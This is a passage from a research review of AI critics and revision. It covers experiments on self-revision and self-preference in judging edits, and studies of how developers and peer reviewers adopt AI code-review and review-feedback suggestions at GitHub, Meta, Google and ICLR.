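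The reviewer's extra effect appeared again with 150 new papers, so it is probably real. The share of the change due to revision alone is less stable. When a program gave the model feedback on how far its proposal was from the original and whether to go further, the change was 0.087, about twice that from the bare instruction. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, plain revision produced only a third to two fifths of the change seen with feedback.

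A proposal isn't better just because it is further from the original paper. In another version of the experiment, the model received a score for how close its proposal was to papers that later cited the original, and an instruction to get closer. Its proposals moved slightly further from those papers instead. The feedback was accurate, but it was a single number with no information about what to change.

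### Whether models reject edits to their own drafts

A model that favors its own writing might reject good edits to it, in which case a different model should do the revising. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (June 2026) tested this with 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as including a particular word or writing entirely in capitals. For each draft, they found one small edit that a program confirmed would fix a violation without breaking any other instruction.

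The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, so its context included its earlier work. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation, without being told which model had written the draft. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

Authors rejected the edits 15.3% of the time and the other models 20.4% of the time. The authors' rate was 5.1 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher. The experiment gives no sign that authors protect their own drafts, which fits the small effects researchers found when they tested self-preference in comparisons without labels.

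The choice of outside model makes the figures hard to interpret, however.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author's rejection rate | Other models' rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The four models that wrote the drafts each rejected about the same share of edits to their own work, while the outside judges' rejection rates varied fivefold. Llama seems unusually likely to accept edits to its own drafts, but those drafts may have gone to stricter outside judges. To separate the two explanations, all the other models would have to judge each draft.

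Rejecting a verified edit isn't always a mistake. A classifier model sorted the 39 rejections by their stated reasons and labeled 38 as objections to a flaw in the edit. In one case, the edit added a required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program checked for the name but not for rhyme, so the edit passed even though it made the poem worse.

An early pilot also suggests that how a system presents edits affects whether models accept them. When Guey and Bougault showed several similar edits for the same draft, models accepted about 44% of them. In roughly half the rejections, the model said another edit had already dealt with the problem. With one edit per draft, acceptance rose to 84%, though the later test also changed how authorship was established, so the number of edits may not explain the whole increase. A developer could easily avoid redundant edits by merging overlapping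 suggestions first.

All four models are older and mid-sized, because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these instructions. The edits were also small, and a model might be less likely to change an argument or a writing style than to add a missing word.

### Criticising the plan or the finished work

Criticising the plan for a long task can prevent wasted work, but the critic hasn't yet seen any results. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compared this with criticism once there are results, using an agent that analyses biological data. The agent answered 50 open-ended questions based on published studies, and GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the published findings. The scores below are averages over three runs.

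| Model running the agent | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Criticising the plan lowered the score for both models. Criticising the finished analysis helped GPT-OSS-120B but not Qwen. In one run that the researchers examined more closely, criticism of the finished analysis made 16 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers clearly better and 9 clearly worse. It made 7 of Qwen's answers better and 12 worse.

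Qwen's losses came mainly from answers that were fairly good before revision. Of the 13 answers that originally scored between 2 and 4, one improved and eight got worse. Of the 33 that originally scored 2 or less, six improved and two got worse. This fits the net-gain formula, since a good draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct material that revision can damage.

Chance probably exaggerates the pattern. The researchers grouped the answers by their scores in one run, so the better groups contain some lucky answers that would tend to score lower in any new run, with or without a critic. The experiment also has no version in which the agent continues its analysis at the end without a critic. GPT-OSS-120B may have gained partly from the extra work the critic prompted, as the writing models did when they were only asked to revise.

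### Keeping an edit only when the score rises

If a checker can score the result, a system can discard edits that don't raise the score, as KARMA does. A wrong diagnosis then wastes computation but doesn't damage the work, unless the score is wrong.

On the biology questions, a perfect check would have kept the better version of each of Qwen's answers, preserving the seven clear improvements and avoiding the 12 clear losses. However, the scores came from comparing the answers with published findings, which a scientist with a new question doesn't have.

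Prompts are easier to test, because a developer can run each version on tasks with known answers. The prompt optimiser in *GEPA* (2025) beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average across six tasks and by up to 20% on one of them, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

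These figures show that combining written diagnoses with measured scores can improve a prompt efficiently, but not how much the score check contributed, because the comparisons are with whole systems that differ in many other ways. The size of the test set also matters, since Hu and Tang measured a gain with only 16 validation tasks and nearly all of it disappeared on fresh ones.

When a task has no answer key, a model can check a revision by comparing it with the draft. Kim and colleagues did this to filter revisions for use as training data. A judge model saw the draft and the revision in random order, without the critique, and only revisions it preferred could go into the training set. Before filtering, revisions based on the trained critic's advice scored 1.29 points higher than those based on gpt-oss-120b's. The difference between models trained on the two sets of filtered revisions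 was only 0.55 points. Discarding bad revisions could make up for some of a critic's weaknesses, but the filter may not fully explain the smaller difference, because training also changed the models in other ways.

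## What developers and reviewers do with a critic's suggestions

People leave most of a critic's suggestions unused, much as the executor did in Yang and colleagues' pipeline. The best evidence comes from code review, because GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects, records each comment and every later change to the code.

### How often suggestions reach the code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each began with a comment on specific lines of a pull request. AI agents such as GitHub's Copilot started 155,397 of them and people started 123,393. Reviewers often suggested replacement code, which the developer who opened the pull request can insert with a click. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from agents and 56.5%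 of the 25,673 from people.

A suggestion counted as adopted only if it led to a change on the same line that left the code more similar to the suggestion than to the original, and the project merged the pull request with that change still in place. Fixing the same problem in a different way didn't count.

People's suggestions were adopted more often for both defects (by 37 percentage points) and general improvements (by 42 points), so the gap doesn't seem to come from agents commenting on different things. But people were also more selective, offering code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for agents. The adoption rates work out to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people, but agents made about five unused suggestions for each adopted one, while people made fewer than one.

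Part of the gap may reflect the reviewer's authority rather than the quality of the comments, because a human reviewer can often hold up a pull request until the author responds, whereas an author can usually ignore a bot. The gap is also smaller on a looser measure that counts any related change to the code. On that measure, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a change when people did the reviewing, compared with 24.5% when an agent made the opening comment.

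An earlier study of simpler tools found a similar gap. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 review tools that run automatically on GitHub. Only four had enough comments to compare with human reviewers' comments. Developers acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of those tools' comments, and on 60% of human reviewers' comments in the same projects over the same period. The study used one language model to classify whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and another to classify whether later changes had addressed it. Together, the models matched human labels about 91% of the time on comments where the file had later changed.

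Vague comments explain only part of the difference. Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 25% of those from the best tool and 75% of those from people. The two tools that commented on particular blocks of code did better than the two that reviewed a whole file at once. Developers made no further change to the file after 87% of the whole-file tools' comments. Most of these tools used OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and the researchers excluded thousands of comments that weren't in English.

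### Why people turn suggestions down

Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 agent suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted, and classified the reasons.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggested code was wrong or would break something | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer reported a fix, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
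| The developer preferred another style or design | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off until later | 8.5% |
| The reply was unclear | 1.0% |

About a third of these developers fixed the problem another way or put off fixing it, so they seem to have agreed that there was a problem. A rejected suggestion can also be correct. If a program only passes odd-length lists to the median function, its author may reasonably decline to handle even-length ones.

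These suggestions aren't typical, because every one of them got a reply. Conversations started by agents ended after the first comment 85% to 87% of the time. A developer who didn't reply may have thought the comment was wrong, fixed the problem, or never read the comment.

Missing replies also make it hard to judge CodeRabbit, a popular review agent. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 projects and found that developers had replied to only 31,073. They accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3% and began a discussion about the other 7.3%. Of all the comments, developers openly accepted 3.4%, openly rejected 5.3% and didn't reply to 91%. Rejections are probably overrepresented among the replies, since a developer who agrees can change the code without replying, while one who disagrees has a reason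 to explain.

Developers rejected comments about bugs and comments about maintainability at almost the same rate, but for different reasons. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about bugs as invalid, for example because the bug didn't exist. They most often rejected comments about maintainability because the advice didn't fit the project's coding practices.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict rejections, so that a tool could hold back comments likely to be rejected. The best model had an F1 score of 76%. F1 combines the share of predicted rejections that are correct with the share of actual rejections that the model finds. If 56.3% of the test comments were rejected, as in the full data, a model that always predicted rejection would score 72%. The filter may therefore be much less useful than it appears from its score.

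The choice of sample can also make adoption look too high. Schön, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions*, studied 440 files that developers had reorganised with ChatGPT's help in 2023. In 344 of them (78%), every word and symbol in the final file also appeared in ChatGPT's suggestion. But the researchers found the files through links to ChatGPT conversations that developers had included when describing their changes, and a developer who discards a suggestion has little reason to link to it. Also, 407 of the 440 files came from one project.

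### What adopted suggestions do to the code

Adopted suggestions from agents made the code grow more than those from people did. Zhong and colleagues applied each of 8,985 adopted suggestions separately to the original file. Agents' suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines, and people's added 0.09.

They also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. The total for a file rose by 0.044 on average after an agent's suggestion and fell by 0.063 after a person's. These changes are small but could add up in a project that accepts thousands of suggestions.

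More complex code isn't necessarily worse. The long median function has two paths where the short one has one, because it handles lists of odd and even length separately, and only the long one is correct. An agent that often suggests missing checks would raise complexity in the same way. Zhong and colleagues measured the code's structure but not its bugs, so they can't show whether the additions were worthwhile. Suggestions from one agent, Greptile, lowered complexity by almost one path on average.

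### Meta's experiment with written fixes

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which a model reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes a change to the code. Before releasing the system more widely, Meta ran two randomised trials to check that the proposed changes didn't slow down reviews.

In the first trial, which began in October 2024, some code changes came with patches from GPT-4o. Those changes spent 5.5% longer in review than the others, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Reviewers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code, even though the patch was meant to help the author.

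Meta then ran a second trial that showed the patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them. Time in review was 0.4% longer with patches and reviewers' viewing time was 1.2% longer, but chance could easily explain both differences. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial. Collapsing the patches for reviewers therefore removed most or all of the delay without making authors less likely to use them.

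Meta later replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model trained on 64,000 past comments and the patches that followed. The share of comments for which authors applied a patch rose to 19.7%. Meta released this model to everyone at once, so other changes between late 2024 and February 2025 could have contributed to the rise.

The system normally shows a patch only if it passes automated checks. Authors applied 21.3% of the patches they saw in the second GPT-4o trial and 28.7% of those from the trained model. Judging from these figures and the overall rates, the share of comments with a patch to show rose from about 50% to 69%. This increase and the higher rate at which authors applied the patches they saw therefore contributed about equally to the overall improvement.

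The rate in use was still far below the model's test score. On 206 selected examples, the trained model exactly reproduced the engineer's final file 68% of the time. Those examples had clear instructions and a known correct patch, which many everyday comments lack. Meta also missed some uses of its patches because it couldn't always recognise those that authors had copied and reworked.

### Applying an edit, closing a thread and solving the problem

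Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that applying an edit, closing a comment thread and solving the problem are separate outcomes. In his example, a function should reject quantities of zero or less, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The developer first reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but fixes nothing. The next version rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A third version is correct, until a later change elsewhere in the program lets zero through again. Someone could close the thread at any of these points.

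Closed threads are much more common than adopted suggestions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. About 71% of the threads were closed (marked as resolved), more than four times the adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found. The two studies cover different projects and mixes of agents, but much of the gap is probably because developers can close a thread either after fixing the problem or after deciding to ignore it. GitHub also lets projects require threads to be closed before a change is accepted. AI agents closed about 1,600 of the threads.

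The table shows how much the rate depends on what a study counts. Alenezi cites the lowest figure, from Google, and the highest, from the appliance maker Beko. Maddila and colleagues cite the other two Google figures.

| What happened | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Author applied a model's edit at Google | All reviewers' comments | 7.5% |
| Author applied a model's edit at Google | Edits the model was confident in | 15% |
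| Developers adopted an agent's code on GitHub | All the agents' code suggestions | 16.6% |
| Author applied a model's patch at Meta | Comments that called for a code change | 19.7% |
| Author applied a model's edit at Google | Edits the reviewer had approved | 22% |
| Author applied a model's patch at Meta | Patches shown to the author | 28.7% |
| Developer accepted a CodeRabbit comment | Comments that got a reply | 36.4% |
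| Someone closed an agent's thread on GitHub | All the agents' comments | 71% |
| Someone resolved an automated comment at Beko | All automated comments | 73.8% |

Google's rate nearly triples, from 7.5% to 22%, depending on which comments or edits it covers. The 7.5% includes comments for which the model proposed no edit, so it measures how much of the total work the tool did. The 22% is closer to the chance that an author will use an edit that has already passed a human check. None of the rates in the table measures how many problems were solved.

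To test how badly a substitute measure can fail, Alenezi wrote small programs with known bugs and put them through invented series of edits. Under one rule, a problem counted as solved as soon as the commented lines changed. This rule was wrong in 460 of the 631 cases where the bug was still present (73%). Running the reviewer's example as a test reduced the error rate to 37%, and running three tests reduced it to 11%. These percentages depend on the edits Alenezi chose, which included partial fixes designed to pass the reviewer's example, so they don't show how often such errors occur in real projects.

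The experiment suggests turning a critic's complaint into tests and keeping them. For the median function, that would mean saving [1, 3, 2, 5] and a few other lists as test inputs and rerunning the tests whenever the relevant code changes. With three tests, this approach caught 80% of the bugs that came back after a fix, while a policy that stopped checking after the first success caught none.

Cynthia and colleagues found that comments with replacement code were the most likely to be resolved, and that long, complex comments were less likely to be. Sun and colleagues also found that developers acted more often on short comments and on those with code. These findings may be a reason to write comments this way, but simple problems are easier to describe briefly and to fix, so the format may not be what persuades developers.

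### A randomised trial with peer reviewers

Unlike logs, a randomised trial can show what people would have done without a critic. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran one at the ICLR 2025 conference, which had 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The critic commented on the reviews rather than the papers. It suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might answer reviewers' questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

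The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted its comments, which only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see. The system ran entirely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two copies drafted comments, others merged them and removed trivial or inaccurate ones, and final checks blocked unhelpful or badly formatted feedback. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

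Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison slightly favours the feedback, because the system left out 2,692 selected reviews that it classed as good enough already and 829 for which its feedback failed the checks. If reviewers revised those left out as often as the control group, the revision rate across all selected reviews was about 24%. The feedback therefore led reviewers to revise about one in seven of the selected reviews, beyond those they would have revised anyway.

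Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that wrote the suggestions, estimated that reviewers used 12,222 of the 69,836 individual suggestions, or about 18%. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average than those in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words, but they were probably more engaged to begin with, so the 14-word difference is the better measure of the effect of feedback.

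Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary by Zou and Thakkar, describes this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the 100 came from reviews whose authors had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to all the reviews that got feedback. Most of those reviews never changed.

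Selecting a reviewer for feedback also made authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

Longer and more specific reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, and the trial didn't test whether reviewers' judgments of the papers improved. The system rarely corrected misunderstandings, because it could do so only by quoting a passage from the paper that proved the reviewer wrong. Nearly all its advice was about making criticisms clearer and better supported, so a reviewer could follow it and still be wrong about the paper.
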